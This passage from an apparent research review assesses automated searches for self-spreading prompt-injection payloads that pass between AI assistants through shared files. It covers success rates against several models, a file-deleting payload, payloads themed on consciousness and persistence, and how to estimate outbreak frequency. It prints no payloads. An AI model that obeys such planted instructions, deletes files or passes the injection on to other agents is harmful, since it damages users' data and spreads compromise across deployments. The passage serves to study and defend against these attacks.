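Some evidence suggests that such training helps against attacks in general. According to OpenAI figures reported by The Hacker News (2026), one type of direct injection discovered by an early version of GPT-Red succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Of all GPT-Red's direct injections, only 0.05% now succeed against Sol. However, GPT-Red took part in Sol's training, so a different attacker might do better. The search in *Share-Borne AI Virus* found a payload that spread between assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, a model in the same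 series. This doesn't contradict the Sol result, because the payload reached Luna indirectly, in files, and the models are different.

### From search results to deployed agents

A search that varies only the payload can miss dangerous networks and schedules. *Share-Borne AI Virus* found that the infected share of Luna assistants ranged from none to all. It compared that share with nine features of the simulations, including group size, clustering and the number of files exchanged, and found no correlation stronger than 0.07 with all models combined. Who reads what, and when, seems to matter a great deal in ways these features don't capture. A search that also varied the workflows might therefore find outbreaks much larger than the average for a given payload.

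In the Luna search, 504 of the 4,002 runs (13%) reached a second hop, while the best payload reached one in 57% of the test runs. Neither figure is the frequency of outbreaks, because neither measures how often a deployed assistant will encounter such a payload. The first depends on which candidates the search happened to try, and the second applies only after somebody has created the payload and placed it in a file that an assistant reads.

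To estimate the number of outbreaks, an analyst would also need to know how often attackers introduce payloads and how many deployments are vulnerable. Suppose attackers plant a payload in 200 randomly chosen deployments a year, and a search has found conditions under which 80% of introductions cause a large outbreak. If one deployment in 100 has those conditions, there will be 1.6 large outbreaks a year on average. With the same search result but only one such deployment in 10,000, there will be about one every 60 years. Random choice is an optimistic assumption, since attackers who can recognise vulnerable deployments will target them.

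A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. After 571 runs, the Grok 4.6 search had reached a second-hop survival of about 20%, compared with about 10% for Luna after a similar number. Luna's rate then stayed near zero for roughly another 1,500 runs before it started to rise. Anyone who had stopped the search during that period might have called Luna resistant. The researchers expect that a longer search would also have found a payload for Grok 4.6, but they didn't test this, and one earlier case is weak evidence.

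The search method also limits what can be found. The main search by Papadopoulos and colleagues did not produce a working version of the file-deleting payload, and they found one only by switching to another method. Ideas of consciousness and persistence appeared in 99% of the evolved payloads, but also in 96% of those the language model wrote before any selection. This theme therefore came mainly from the model rather than from selection, and there may be effective payloads of a kind that the model rarely writes. A search that draws on such a narrow range of payloads may also not be a hard test of the warning that made agents immune.

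If a search tries 299 random candidates from the same language model and none spreads, it can establish with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1% of that model's candidates would. This bound does not apply to candidates from human attackers or a different model, which would be drawn from another set.

Successful payloads may not transfer either. During the DeepSeek-V4-Pro search, how well a payload spread depended on which company hosted the model, and the researchers had to keep searching for one that worked across hosts. If a change of host can matter that much, a payload found in a simulator may well fail against a deployed agent with other instructions, tools and memory. A payload that fails in the simulator could also work against a deployed agent that lacks the simulated agent's protections.

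Data from deployed systems could narrow this uncertainty, but so far they mostly cover attempted attacks. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts on Moltbook within 72 hours that contained prompt injections aimed at AI readers. To estimate a reproduction number, researchers would also need to know how many agents read those posts, how many obeyed them, and how many of those passed the injection on.
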